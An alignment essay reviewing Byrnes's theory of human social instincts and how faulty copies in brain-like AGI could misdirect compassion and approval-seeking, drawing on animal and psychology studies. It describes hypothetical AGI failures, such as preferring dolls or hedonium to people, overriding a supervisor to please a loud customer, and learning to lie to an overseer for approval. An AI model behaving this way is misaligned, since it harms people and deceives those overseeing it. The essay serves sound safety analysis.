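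That post concerns learned guesses about reward, but the 2024 version of the social-instincts paper cited it as a warning about the concept finder too. Suppose, under the toy rule for predictors, that the thought of Zoe in pain starts with a value of 0.5 because it shares a concept with the agent's own pain. Whenever she is hurt, the agent's body signals no injury, so the correct label is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value falls to about 0.06 after twenty such occasions. Defer-to-predictor mode can't prevent this, because the body supplies direct evidence every time. The AGI would still recognise Zoe's pain but care about it less and less, so it might fail a test of compassion in its second month that it had passed in its first week.

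Reversing the sign has the most dramatic result, because a friend's suffering becomes rewarding. People already have a negative half of the scale, which makes an enemy's suffering rewarding and which engineers might choose to leave out. A wiring error at the circuit's output would make the AGI respond this way to friends. The error could also reinforce itself, if Byrnes is right that pleasant thoughts of someone move that person towards the friendly end of the scale. The AGI would enjoy Zoe's distress, like her more because of it, and then enjoy her distress more. In the normal circuit, a friend's constant misery makes thoughts of that friend unpleasant and weakens the bond, which is sad but less harmful.

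The last failure can happen even when every part works. The concept finder trains on the agent's own feelings, and a machine might not have any that resemble ours. If the machine never feels pain, the concept finder has no pain signal to predict, so p for someone else's pain stays at zero. A machine without a face also can't learn from its own experience that smiling goes with pleasure, though it could learn this from films and books.

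A copy of the empathy trigger might need only a single scale of pleasure and displeasure, since any reinforcement learner already estimates reward on a similar scale. But those estimates would track what rewards the machine. If only finishing tasks rewards it, it may see delight in a colleague who has cleared his inbox and little in one who has fallen in love. *Social drives 1* describes a human version of the problem, in which people with strong sympathy but poor social attention put others in situations that they themselves would enjoy.

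### Evidence and objections

Byrnes is most confident in the innate detectors and the short-term predictors. He feels "pretty good" about the steps involving attention and the reading of feelings, but he describes the compassion circuit, which would determine what an AGI cares about, as speculative and "oversimplified at best".

Experiments show that rats, like humans, can help others flexibly. Cristina Márquez and colleagues (2015) found that rats would choose the arm of a maze that benefited another rat, and Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats selectively freed trapped rats. Byrnes attributes the selectivity to friendliness. He adds that neither result requires his circuit, since rats might squeak in a particular way when they are happy, and other rats might find the squeak rewarding to hear. He also looked for evidence that rats go out of their way to harm rats they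 hate and found none, so if rats have the circuit, they may have only its friendly half.

One reader doubted that "she's happy" and "I'm happy" have enough in common for a predictor trained on the second to recognise the first. If the match were loose, the reader added, people could reward themselves all day by imagining that their friends were happy. Byrnes replied that the two thoughts need only overlap, as "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" do. He also said that people can't simply believe what they like; for example, someone at a desk in Boston can't sincerely think he is diving off Madagascar. He left out part of his answer because he didn't want to discuss the details of brain algorithms in public, so others can't check that part.

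Another reader asked Byrnes about envy of a friend who wins an award, admiration for a rival, and pity for a wounded enemy. These cases are awkward for the formula, which predicts pleasure in the first and satisfaction in the third. Byrnes reclassifies envy as frustrated craving, like that of someone who loves juice and has to watch Sally drink hers. For the other two, he suggests that the friend-or-enemy sign can flip within a second or two as attention moves from one aspect of a person to another.

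Such flips in sign may well happen, but they make the theory hard to refute. The reader remarked that Byrnes seemed to be adding mechanisms as he went, and proposed measuring activity in the cheek and brow muscles while people thought about a rival's good and bad sides in turn. If the flips occur, expressions of liking and hostility should alternate instead of appearing together. Byrnes doubted that the result would settle anything, since a mixed expression might come from two states in quick succession. He also expected to be able to explain either outcome of a proposed study of stage fright. He admits the danger of inventing explanations after the fact, and says that much of his reply was early brainstorming.

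His explanation of Phoebe has the same weakness. If one circuit produces both drives, compassionate people should also crave approval, but in his experience the two vary fairly independently. Differences in when the detectors fire could explain this, but they could explain almost any pattern. He does predict that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, want status more than they feel compassion, though he hasn't checked this and doesn't hold it strongly.

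A complete wiring diagram of a brain would provide a better test, because it could show whether any group of cells receives both the output of a face detector and a reading of another's feelings. Byrnes thinks that such a diagram for a mouse is years rather than decades away, and that with enough money one for a primate or even a human could arrive well before AGI. Showing that those cells produce compassion would still take experiments on living animals.

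### Rival accounts of empathy

Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that the brain needs no special circuit for empathy. An animal can't experience every situation, so it has to learn to guess how rewarding a new one would be. Its brain represents "I am hurt" and "she is hurt" in similar ways, because this is an efficient way to model the world. The animal therefore applies a guess that suits the first to the second as well. The result is basic empathy, which evolution can then extend or adapt to circumstances. In many cases evolution has reduced it, for instance towards rivals.

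Byrnes replies to Millidge with the case of tofu and feta, which is a good reply if the learner keeps learning. The reply is weaker if people's fortunes are linked. In the toy rule, the value for someone else's distress settles at the fraction of those occasions when the agent is also distressed. In a family that goes hungry together, that fraction might be large. One reader made a similar point about young animals that depend on others for everything. Byrnes answered that people drop childhood lessons when circumstances change. For example, he learned as a boy that he mustn't drive, but once he was old enough, he drove without hesitation.

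Cecilia Heyes also attributes the automatic part of empathy to learning. Babies hear themselves cry when they are upset, feel emotions at the same time as the people around them, and see their carers mirror their expressions. Each experience pairs a feeling with its outward sign. Byrnes's third step needs pairings like these, so the two accounts could both be partly right. If Heyes is right about the rest, an AGI would need someone to mirror its expressions as well as copies of the innate parts.

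*Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* starts from evolution instead, proposing that our ancestors first evolved circuits for modelling other apes and then built their models of themselves from the same circuits. Other people's emotions therefore register in the same place as our own, and we empathize by default with whatever seems similar to us. An AGI built this way might find humans too unlike itself to empathize with them by default.

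People don't always feel what the other person feels, which is hard to reconcile with an account based on shared activity. A reader of *Against empathy-by-default* described winning a game with a sudden comeback, accurately picturing the opponent's dismay, and smiling. Byrnes's circuit easily accounts for this because it detects the feeling first and then applies a positive or negative sign. A theory based only on shared activity would need an extra step to turn dismay into glee.

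*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023) bases caring on perspective-taking. People constantly predict what others want, even when two of them lift a table and each has to choose an end. On this account, caring adds one component, which makes it rewarding to see those predicted wishes fulfilled. In the post's example, someone with no interest in dolls can be glad that a friend who collects them has found a new one, and would want to know if the friend lost interest in them.

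That account and Byrnes's could lead to AGIs that behave differently. An agent that valued other people's wishes would have a reason to respect a friend's choice to struggle with something difficult, while one that valued their apparent pleasure would have a reason to slip an antidepressant into her drink. Byrnes accepts that Sympathy Reward pushes people in that second direction, and credits Approval Reward with holding them back. An AGI with Sympathy Reward and a faulty copy of Approval Reward would be dangerous to the people it cared about.

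*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* optimistically concludes that any AI able to predict human wishes already has most of what it needs to care about them. But the remaining component would still have to find those predictions among everything else the AI has learned, which is the symbol grounding problem again. Byrnes's five steps are an attempt to solve that problem, at least for feelings.

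A simpler possibility is that people have innate detectors for signs of distress, such as crying. Byrnes doubts that facial expressions work this way, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He also argues that if subtle expressions set off innate reactions many times a day, we would be much better at noticing them. Neither argument rules out a detector for cries. A short-term predictor could then extend the reaction from the sound of crying to a letter with bad news, much as it extends the fear of spiders to the word "spider".

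Such a detector would be easier to copy than Byrnes's mechanism, because it wouldn't need the machine to have human-like feelings or to turn its attention away from them. It would have more trouble detecting embarrassment or boredom, which have no distinctive sound. A machine that relied on it might also neglect anyone who suffered quietly.

Some AI researchers have tried to produce shared activity directly in language models. In self-other overlap training, which Marc Carauleanu has championed, they adjust a model so that its internal activity on a text about itself becomes more like its activity on a matching text about someone else. They hope the model will then be less likely to deceive people. *Against empathy-by-default* mentions that Carauleanu has made claims similar to Millidge's.

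The training has an advantage over Millidge's default because it is designed to push the model's representations of itself and others together, and can keep doing so. Once it stops, any later training that rewards the model for distinguishing itself from others could separate them again. In Byrnes's scheme, the overlap is only one part of the mechanism. The gate and the flag track whose feeling it is, and without that information an agent could not tell whether to comfort Zoe or itself.

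## Compassion for the wrong objects

An AGI that reads feelings accurately could still respond to the wrong beings' feelings. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes uses "moral circle" for the set of beings whose apparent happiness rewards the AGI and whose apparent misery punishes it. In the toy formula R = w × Σ c(x) f(x), a being x is in the circle if c(x) is above zero. Errors in c(x) would exclude people (false negatives) or include teddy bears (false positives).

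Byrnes counts these as errors only relative to what the designers hoped for. He doesn't try to settle which beings deserve concern, a question people disagree about and change their minds on. He thinks human detectors reliably produce concern for family members and none for bacteria. Flies fall in between, since some people care about their feelings and others don't.

If a very powerful agent cares about the wrong objects, people can end up as neglected as if it didn't care about them at all. Even if it also cares about people, it may favor objects that are easier to please. This error may look much less serious than not caring about people, because someone who fusses over teddy bears does little harm, but that person has far less power.

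### Infant features

Lorenz proposed in 1943 that certain features of small children make adults want to look after them. Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz’s classic ‘baby schema’*, translate his list from the German. The list includes a large head with a domed forehead, large eyes set low, chubby cheeks, short thick limbs, a rounded body and a soft, elastic surface. He later added clumsy movement. Lorenz expected dolls and animals to produce the same response, so his original proposal already described a detector with many false positives. His well-known drawing mostly pairs appealing adult animals with less appealing relatives, such as a jerboa with a hare and a robin with a golden oriole.

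*Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception* (Glocker, Langleben and colleagues, 2009) tested the idea by altering photographs of 17 infants. One version of each face was rounder, with a higher forehead, larger eyes and a smaller nose and mouth, and another version had the opposite changes. Every feature stayed within two standard deviations of the average so that the faces still looked normal. The final analysis included 62 students who rated how cute each face was and another 44 who rated how much they would like to take care of the infant. The more babyish versions scored higher than the unaltered photographs on both scales, and the less babyish versions scored lower.

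Men and women gave similar cuteness ratings but differed in how much they wanted to give care. Women's caregiving ratings rose again between the unaltered faces and the most babyish ones, while men's did not. The same perception can therefore motivate people to different degrees, and an engineer could copy the detector correctly but make a mistake in connecting it to the drive. However, the experiment measured what students said about pictures, not how they would care for a real baby.

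The response extends well beyond human infants. In *Preferences for Infant Facial Features in Pet Dogs and Cats*, Archer and Monton (2010) asked 163 people to rate the attractiveness of faces from 1 to 7. Puppies averaged 5.66 and human infants 5.64. Teddy bears with infant features averaged 4.24, against 3.93 for those without, though the difference came entirely from one of the two pairs of bears. The babyish bears also scored well above real adult cats without infant features, which averaged 3.37. Attractiveness ratings don't measure compassion, but these give no sign of a detector that favors human babies. Parents rated human infants higher than non-parents did, while both groups rated the other babyish faces about the same, so experience may help direct the response toward human infants.

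It is less clear that the response is innate. The raters were adults or students who had already seen many babies and toys. *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception* (Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues, 2014) found that children aged three to six looked longer at the more babyish versions of human, dog and cat faces. Even these children were several years older than the newborns tested in the experiments on faces.

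Kawaguchi and Waller also warn that researchers use "baby schema" both for infants in general and for a set of cute features that an adult might have. Eye size alone predicts cuteness poorly, and the features seem to work together. When researchers applied the usual facial measurements to Barbary macaques, the scores did not predict how cute people found the animals. An engineer who copied the list of features could therefore build a detector that responds to a different range of things than the human one does.

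### Cuckoos and exaggerated cues

A common cuckoo hatches in another bird's nest and soon throws out the host's eggs or chicks. The hosts then feed the cuckoo as much as they would have fed their whole brood. In *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) investigated how a single cuckoo chick gets reed warblers to bring so much food. Its size alone did not explain this, because a single blackbird or song thrush chick did not get as much food. The cuckoo's rapid call sounds like several hungry chicks at once. When the researchers played recordings of it beside a blackbird chick, the warblers brought enough food for a whole brood, Times Higher Education reported.

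The warblers' response to begging normally helps their own young. The cuckoo exploits it by producing the begging cue when the warblers' own chicks are absent. Some cuckoos can adjust the cue during their lives. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, whose chicks at first beg like the chicks of their usual host, the superb fairy-wren. After researchers moved young cuckoos to the nests of buff-rumped thornbills, the cuckoos' calls gradually became more like those of thornbill chicks.

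An artificial cue can also work better than the natural one. Herring gull chicks peck at a parent's bill to get food. According to Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck found in 1950 that an extremely long, thin model bill drew more pecks than a normal one. A thin red rod with three white bands also drew more pecks than an accurate model of a parent's head. Biologists call such an exaggerated cue a supernormal stimulus. *Tinbergen revisited* points out that the original data on bill patches favoured black, although later writers often cite them as showing a preference for red. This correction does not concern the rod.

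One plausible explanation is that natural selection shaped the detector only for objects that chicks actually met. If a parent's bill was the longest, thinnest and reddest object near the nest, chicks could always find it by favouring longer, thinner and redder objects. This rule would need an upper limit only if chicks met more extreme objects, such as an artificial rod.

Exaggerated cues don't always elicit more care. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) reports that exaggerated begging calls reduced care in a host that the parasite seldom uses. A cue that triggers a detector in one bird species may fail to trigger the detector in a similar species.

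Archer and Monton cite a study of a historical collection of teddy bears, which found that the bears became more babyish over the decades. Toymakers only had to keep making the bears that sold, and didn't need to understand the human response to infants.

### What a powerful optimizer could build

An AGI could do the same kind of search much faster. Suppose its detector wrongly accepts one in 100,000 possible objects. A household robot that came across 100 new objects a day would find one that fooled the detector about once every three years, and its makers might never see this happen. But if the robot searched a billion designs in simulation, it would find about 10,000 that the detector wrongly accepted, and could build whichever was cheapest to build or produced the strongest response.

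Even a weak false positive could lead an AGI that only maximized this sum to buy dolls instead of making people happier. Suppose that making a person happier by 0.2 on the scale of f costs $100, and that c is 0.95 for people. The reward is then 0.19, or 0.0019 per dollar. A doll with a painted smile costs $1, appears perfectly happy (f = 1) and has a c of 0.6, so it yields 0.6 per dollar, over 300 times as much. If learning cut the doll's c to a hundredth of its original value, the doll would still yield about three times as much per dollar as the person.

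The calculation assumes that the rewards from separate dolls add up, but human compassion doesn't seem to work like that. A reader of *Social drives 1* pointed out that people's compassion does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, and often fades into numbness unless one victim stands out. If an AGI's reward depended only on the being it was attending to, a second doll would add little. The AGI would then have reason to look for one doll that was extremely effective at triggering the reward, instead of a billion ordinary ones. This would use fewer resources, but the doll could still take the AGI's attention away from people.

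The calculation also assumes that the AGI is trying to maximize the reward itself, which isn't true of every agent that learns from rewards. An agent that wants its detector to fire would treat people, dolls and an electrode as different ways to make it fire, and would accept an offer to send a signal straight to the detector's output. An agent that has come to care about Zoe would turn the offer down, because the signal wouldn't help her. On Byrnes's account of desire, this agent wants Zoe to be happy, and the reward explains why it came to care about her.

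This second kind of agent has no reason to look for a better doll, but it may already care about dolls because of faulty labels early in its life. If so, it would want to protect them and perhaps make more. It may also come across a supernormal doll by accident, as a reed warbler comes across a cuckoo, and acquire a new desire from the reward that follows.

Other people could also exploit an AGI's misdirected compassion. Byrnes notes that anyone who cares about your feelings gives you a way to manipulate them, by feeling or faking the right emotion. A company that knew what triggered an AGI's sympathy could build those features into its products, including the infant-like names and avatars that researchers already use in experiments on AI. An agent that only wants its detector to fire becomes more dangerous as it gets better at searching for triggers. The danger from an agent that cares about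 particular things depends more on what it learned to care about and who can interact with it.

### Rats that free trapped rats

Experiments on rats provide some of the clearest evidence that early company can limit which others an individual feels compassion for. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) put a free rat in an arena with another rat shut inside a clear plastic tube, whose door the free rat could open, for an hour a day over 12 days. A rat counted as an opener if it opened the door on two consecutive days and at least three times in all. The free rats were all white males of one strain, and the trapped rats were either of that strain or of a black-and-white one.

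| Free rat's company | Trapped rat | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| Own strain | Cagemate of own strain | 6 of 8 |
| Own strain | Strangers of own strain | 10 of 12 |
| Own strain | Strangers of other strain | 4 of 16 |
| A cagemate of other strain | That cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Two earlier weeks with one rat of other strain | Strangers of other strain | 8 of 12 |
| Other strain from birth | Strangers of own strain | 1 of 8 |
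| Other strain from birth | Strangers of other strain | 5 of 8 |

The rats in the last two rows had grown up with foster mothers and littermates of the other strain. They generally ignored trapped strangers of their own strain, so neither their genes nor familiarity with their own bodies was enough to make them help. The one exception had shared a nest with another pup of its own strain until it was 11 days old, longer than any of the others had.

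The fostered rats were more anxious than the rest, and those that opened the door took longer to start. The experiment had no group fostered within its own strain, so it can't show whether fostering itself caused these differences. Fostering doesn't explain why the two fostered groups differed from each other, but chance might, since each group had only eight rats. The researchers' test gave p = 0.04 for that difference, just under the usual threshold for significance, while Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives about 0.12. The finding that two weeks with one unfamiliar rat changed how rats treated strangers of its strain comes from somewhat larger groups.

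Researchers also disagree about why rats open the door. They may want to end the other rat's distress or to have company, since both rats stay in the arena afterwards. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) found in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate* that rats opened the door faster and more often for a cagemate than for an empty tube, which fits either motive. Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016) found in *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* that an anti-anxiety drug reduced helping, which suggests that the helper's own distress is part of the motive. If rats mainly want company, the table shows whom they want to be with, which could differ from whom they sympathize with.

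If an AGI's sympathy depended on early company in the same way, one that spent its first months among simulated characters might later help those characters and ignore people. More hopefully, rats that lived with a single member of the other strain went on to help strangers of that strain. Briefer contact was not enough for most rats, which remained unhelpful after twelve daily sessions with trapped strangers of an unfamiliar strain.

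### Learning not to notice

An AGI with accurate detectors could still learn to exclude people from its compassion, because it can avoid the pain of sympathy by not noticing that someone is suffering. *Social drives 1* treats this avoidance as one source of dehumanization, Byrnes's broad term for false negatives about people.

A factory owner whose machines injure his workers can leave the accident reports unread. If he reads them, he can think of the workers as units of labour, or decide that they are troublemakers who deserve no pity. He can also come to feel that they hardly matter to him, or persuade himself that they are recovering well. Each of these responses acts on a different part of Byrnes's circuit. The owner needn't choose any of them deliberately, because a thought that makes him feel better is more likely to come back.

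Byrnes bases this account on his theory and everyday experience, and cites no experiments on dehumanization. He uses "dehumanization" broadly enough to cover two different states of mind. Someone who sees a worker as a machine has stopped thinking about the worker's feelings, whereas someone who enjoys humiliating an enemy must be thinking about the enemy's feelings. Cruelty is therefore poor evidence that the cruel person has failed to recognise a human being. If engineers left out the circuit's hostile half, as Byrnes suggests they could, they might prevent the enjoyment of suffering without preventing indifference to it.

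A more powerful AGI would have more ways to avoid noticing suffering. A factory owner can look away from injured people, but an AGI that managed a city could move them somewhere without cameras or give them drugs that made them look cheerful. Its detectors would still be accurate, so testing them would not reveal that the AGI had changed their inputs.

A short-term predictor can respond to a thought alone, so believing that a friend is suffering elsewhere can hurt. To escape this reaction, an AGI with that part of the mechanism would have to avoid thinking about the suffering as well as seeing it, which is harder for an agent that needs accurate beliefs to plan.

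### Would an intelligent agent know better?

A highly intelligent AGI would know that a doll feels nothing, so perhaps it would stop caring about dolls whatever its detector did. This objection has some force in Byrnes's theory, because an AGI that never thought of the doll as happy or sad would have an f of zero for it, and a high value of c would make no difference. Knowledge can change human sympathy in this way, as when someone reads about bees and begins to think of them as having feelings.

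But f depends on which concepts become active, and these need not match the agent's considered beliefs. A painted smile might briefly activate the concept of pleasure, even in an agent that knows what paint is. In *Isn't It Cute*, 57 participants viewed pictures of car fronts, some of which the researchers had made more babyish, for instance by enlarging the headlights. The participants responded more positively to the babyish cars, both in their ratings and in the activity of their facial muscles, and the effect was no weaker on the second viewing. Presumably none of them thought the cars were babies, so their knowledge evidently did not remove the initial response. However, two viewings can't show whether the response would last for years, and liking a car is much weaker than caring about it.

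People can also know that their concern has no real object and still feel it, as when they cry over a fictional death. They rarely ruin themselves for a doll, because they care about other things and answer to other people. Their knowledge may therefore only stop them from acting on the feeling, without changing the feeling itself. An AGI with few other drives would have less to keep it from acting on such a feeling.

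A whole society's reactions may change over time. Byrnes speculates that until some point between about 1300 and 800 BC, realistic images generally seemed alive to adults in the Near East. Mesopotamians fed and dressed their idols and took them to visit other idols. If he is right, culture later weakened a reaction that capable adults had lived with for centuries. But Mesopotamians could also have treated idols this way for religious reasons that didn't depend on the statues triggering social instincts.

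Sometimes people disagree about whether the object of compassion has feelings. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Byrnes considers Lemoine's efforts to help it a real example of a false positive. But Lemoine believed that LaMDA had feelings, so telling him to act on what he knew would not have changed his mind.

Feelings can also influence beliefs. Byrnes describes someone with a gnawing worry that insects might be suffering on a vast scale. The person's mind comes up with a story to explain the worry, whether or not the story is true. An AGI that reacted to dolls as if they were people might likewise give too much weight to weak arguments that dolls can feel. Better reasoning would help, but only if the AGI wanted to find out that it was wrong.

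Knowledge most reliably removes concern when it corrects a belief that the concern depends on. If an AGI protects a doll only because it thinks the doll is in pain, evidence that the doll can't feel pain will remove its reason. If it simply values the doll, as a gosling seeks out the boot it has imprinted on, the same evidence gives it no reason to stop. Learning that an engineer's mistake caused the attachment wouldn't give it a reason either, just as parents don't stop loving their children when they learn that evolution gave them that love.

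The objection also fails when the AGI has no false belief to correct. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* warns that Sympathy Reward alone might lead a superintelligence to strap people to tables and put them on heroin drips, or to fill the universe with "hedonium", hypothetical matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Unlike a doll, hedonium would feel something. The AGI could know everything about hedonium and still prefer it to people, because it would be the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

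### Copying errors and ordinary differences

People disagree about whom to care about, so an AGI that cared about unusual things wouldn't necessarily be a faulty copy. If it cared about bees, for instance, some people would agree with it. Byrnes expects such differences over intermediate cases like insects, where knowledge, culture and friends all have an influence. A copying error could also affect cases where people hardly disagree. For example, an AGI might feel nothing for the people who raised it, or feel devoted to a pattern on a calibration chart.

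Evolution has kept human variation away from some of these extremes. People whose detectors excluded their own children would probably have left fewer descendants, so their genes would have become rarer. A circuit written by an engineer has not gone through this selection and only has to pass the tests the engineer thought of.

Human errors vary from person to person. If one person in a thousand cared more about dolls than about children, the other 999 could still look after the children. But if a company ran a thousand copies of one AGI, all of them could have the same fault. If they consulted one another, their agreement would not be evidence that they were right.

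Comparing an AGI with people would therefore catch some errors, if the comparison covered the range of human concern and not just the average. But designers may not always want an AGI to match people. Byrnes is inclined to tune an AGI to respond to people and not to animals, although human detectors also seem to respond to appealing animals. He expects animals to do well enough under such an AGI to the extent that people want them to, and thinks people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice from them.

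An AGI could also fail by matching people too closely. Byrnes's example of a false negative is indifference to the suffering of slaves, which was common among people whose detectors were presumably normal. An AGI with a perfect copy of those detectors might learn the same indifference if it grew up in a slaveholding society.

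## Approval sought from the wrong audience

Most people want others to be happy, and to be happy with them. Byrnes attributes both desires to the same circuit. An AGI with a faulty copy of that circuit might want approval too much, or from the wrong person. It might also learn to collect signs of approval when nobody actually approves, or try to please an audience that exists only in its own predictions.

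### Cues that someone is thinking of you

On Byrnes's account, the wish for approval comes from moments when the compassion circuit fires while the other person is thinking about you. Eye contact is the clearest example. As he pointed out in the 2024 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, when someone looks you in the eye, their face sets off your detectors while yours sets off theirs.

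Byrnes treats eye contact as one case of being the target of someone's orienting reflex. When Zoe turns to face you, her whole face comes into view, which can trigger a face detector even if she is wearing sunglasses. Her speaking to you has a similar effect, since she chooses when to speak. Byrnes expects animals to have had this sensitivity for a long time, because a mouse should switch from hiding to running once a fox has turned towards it.

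A mouse benefits from detecting that a fox has noticed it, but it doesn't need the fox's approval. Caring about the observer's feelings also requires the compassion circuit. The explanation requires only some cues that get stronger when a person turns toward you, not a dedicated eye-contact detector. If an engineer copied the newborn's response to faces but not its preference for direct gaze, the AGI's desire for approval would therefore probably be weaker but still present.

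### The mix of firings

A toy formula shows how the balance could vary. Let n₁ be the number of times a day the circuit fires while the other person is thinking about you, and n₀ the number of times it fires while they are thinking about something else. Let a₁ and a₀ be your average arousal on those occasions. If other people's feelings are equally strong in both cases, the share of the circuit's reward that counts as Approval Reward is

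share = n₁a₁ / (n₁a₁ + n₀a₀)

Someone with 200 firings of the first kind at an arousal of 0.5, and 800 of the second at 0.1, would have a share of 56 per cent. Phoebe, who barely reacts to people in the background in Byrnes's example, might live among the same people but have an a₀ of 0.02, which would make her share 86 per cent.

Byrnes suggests that many autistic people have the reverse pattern. He supposes that their arousal rises easily, so they respond often and strongly to a distant voice or a figure in the corner of the eye, and find eye contact so overwhelming that they learn to avoid it. With 40 firings at 0.9 and 800 at 0.3, the 40 stronger firings would contribute 13 per cent of the total, weighted by strength. He offers this pattern as a reason why many autistic people seem to care less about being admired, while their compassion is closer to typical.

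All of this is conjecture. Phoebe is imaginary, the numbers are invented, and Byrnes qualifies his description of autism with "if I understand correctly". Aversion to eye contact is common among autistic people, but that doesn't show that the aversion changes what they come to want. One reader of *Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025), who described herself as autistic, said she cared very little about others but was acutely sensitive to their opinions of her. Byrnes suggested several explanations, including that she might have trouble noticing her own emotions, and called them "super speculative".

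In the same exchange he guessed that narcissistic personality disorder comes mainly from unusually strong arousal at receiving attention. He thinks that even stronger arousal makes a person avoid attention, which looks more like autism. If he is right, an engineer who made an indifferent AGI respond more strongly to attention might get one that craved it, or one that avoided people.

### One AGI that people talk to and another that only watches

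Suppose a company uses a brain-like AGI to run a help desk. The AGI sees and hears people only when they address it, so n₀ is zero and Approval Reward's share is 100 per cent. By Byrnes's reasoning, it would learn to want people to be pleased with it. It would have no practice in helping people who wouldn't find out they had been helped, such as a customer with a billing error she would never notice.

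But the help-desk AGI might acquire more sympathy than the formula suggests. Phoebe often sees happy strangers without feeling much reward, so her brain can learn that what matters is people being happy with her. The AGI lacks that contrast, because when its customers are happy, they are usually happy with it. If its learning algorithm split the credit between customers being happy with it and customers being happy in general, as in the example of the doll and its box, each would get half the value. A few customers who were happy about something else, such as a new baby, would shift more of the value towards happiness in general. Even training entirely on conversations would therefore leave its motives uncertain.

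Suppose another company raises an AGI on videos alone. Nobody in the videos is thinking about the AGI, so n₁ is zero. Byrnes concludes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that watching YouTube can lead to Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward. This AGI would want people to be happy but wouldn't mind if they hated what it did to them, so it could end up putting them on heroin drips.

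Many people in videos look into the lens and say hello. A crude detector would respond to a presenter as if she were addressing the AGI. If 300 of its 1,000 daily firings came from presenters, at an arousal of 0.5, and the other 700 came at 0.1, presenters would account for 68 per cent of the total arousal. An AGI that knew the presenters couldn't see it might care more about people who talk to cameras than about anyone else. An AGI that hadn't worked this out could learn to want the approval of presenters who would never know it existed.

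Byrnes would have the AGI watch videos and then talk with live people, who might give it a problem and say "great!" when it solved it. Its programmers could also use a classifier to choose whose praise counted.

### Whose approval counts

Byrnes's nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared whether a four-year-old who idolised him admired him. Byrnes used to think that how much you value someone's good opinion depends on how much you like or admire them. He now thinks it depends on how much arousal you feel when dealing with them, which reflects how high the stakes seem. For example, praise from a boss can matter a great deal even if you admire her only mildly. His older post, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, now opens with a June 2026 note advising people not to bother reading it.

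The two accounts are hard to tell apart from everyday experience. Rejection by someone you admire can hurt badly, which raises the stakes, and high stakes may in turn increase your admiration. The difference matters to an engineer, though, because admiration can depend on a considered view of someone's character, while arousal also responds to crude cues. Byrnes thinks people react innately to height, because a tall opponent might win a fight. To a robot with a copy of that reaction and a camera at knee level, everyone would seem imposing.

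A badly calibrated arousal signal could make an AGI defer to whoever was loudest. Suppose a customer shouts for a refund that the rules forbid, while the AGI's supervisor quietly objects. In the formula r = f · s · a · p, assume that f = 1, that both people count as close friends (s = 1), and that arousal (a) is 0.9 for the customer and 0.2 for the supervisor. Pleasing the customer moderately (p = 0.5) gives a reward of 0.45. Even if the supervisor became as unhappy as possible (p = −1), the punishment would be only 0.2, so the AGI would pay the refund.

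People have some protection against wanting to please someone who threatens them, because that person usually starts to seem like an enemy. High arousal then strengthens hostility instead of the wish to please. If engineers left out the circuit's hostile half by fixing the friend-or-enemy sign as positive, they would also remove this protection. A bully would then count as a friend whose feelings mattered more than anyone else's. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes worries instead that an AGI built this way, without spite, might be unable to recognise it in others. He thinks engineers may have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training.

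Arousal also depends on learning who can affect your life, and this could mislead an AGI even without a copying error. The people who could shut it down might matter most to it, and a thief who stole its hardware would have that power too. If the AGI became so powerful that nobody could affect it, dealing with people might no longer feel important. According to Byrnes, seeing someone as unimportant is one reason their disapproval can fail to hurt.

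### Do pictures of eyes change behaviour?

If a crude sign of being watched can trigger the wish for approval, a picture of eyes might make people behave better. In 2005 Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler tested this with a game in which one person receives money and decides how much to share with an anonymous stranger. When the computer screen showed a stylised pair of eyes, almost twice as many people gave something.

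The next year Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts reported an experiment in a university coffee room where people paid for drinks through an honesty box. For ten weeks, the picture on the price notice alternated weekly between eyes and flowers. Relative to the amount of milk they used, people paid nearly three times as much in the weeks with eyes.

In 2009 Mary Rigdon and colleagues reduced the cue to three dots, which is close to the template that Johnson and Morton proposed for newborns. People played the sharing game after seeing the dots arranged either like two eyes above a mouth or upside down. Those who saw the face-like arrangement gave more, though the effect came mainly from men.

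Later analyses disagree about how much of this is real. In 2013, Nettle and colleagues pooled results from the sharing game and concluded that eyes make people more likely to give something but don't raise the average gift. The same year, Adam Sparks and Pat Barclay found that eyes increased generosity after a short exposure but not after a long one. In 2017, two larger meta-analyses by Stefanie Northover and colleagues found no reliable effect on how much people gave or whether they gave anything. But a 2019 meta-analysis by Keith Dear and colleagues found that eyes reduced antisocial acts, such as littering and theft, by about a third.

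The early experiments probably exaggerated the effect, especially the one in the coffee room, which compared only ten weekly totals from a single group of people. Pictures of eyes may also discourage bad behaviour in a different way than they encourage generosity, since they could remind a thief of security cameras.

None of these results is a strong test of Byrnes's theory. A picture of eyes might set the conspecific flag and cause some arousal, but it gives little clue to what the watcher feels, so p in the formula has no clear value. To feel approved of, people would have to imagine an observer and that observer's feelings. Adults have also had years to learn that pictures can't see them. A newly started AGI would not have learned this, so the weak effect in adults is only limited reassurance about posters in its first room.

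### Signs of approval

An AGI could seek approval from the right person and still learn the wrong lesson from getting it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines designers who want their AGI to value the approval of a man called Hugh. Hugh admires honesty, so they hope the AGI will become honest. But Hugh may approve of many things the AGI does, not all of them involving honesty, and he will show his approval each time. The AGI is therefore likely to learn to come across in whatever way pleases Hugh, even if that means lying to him.

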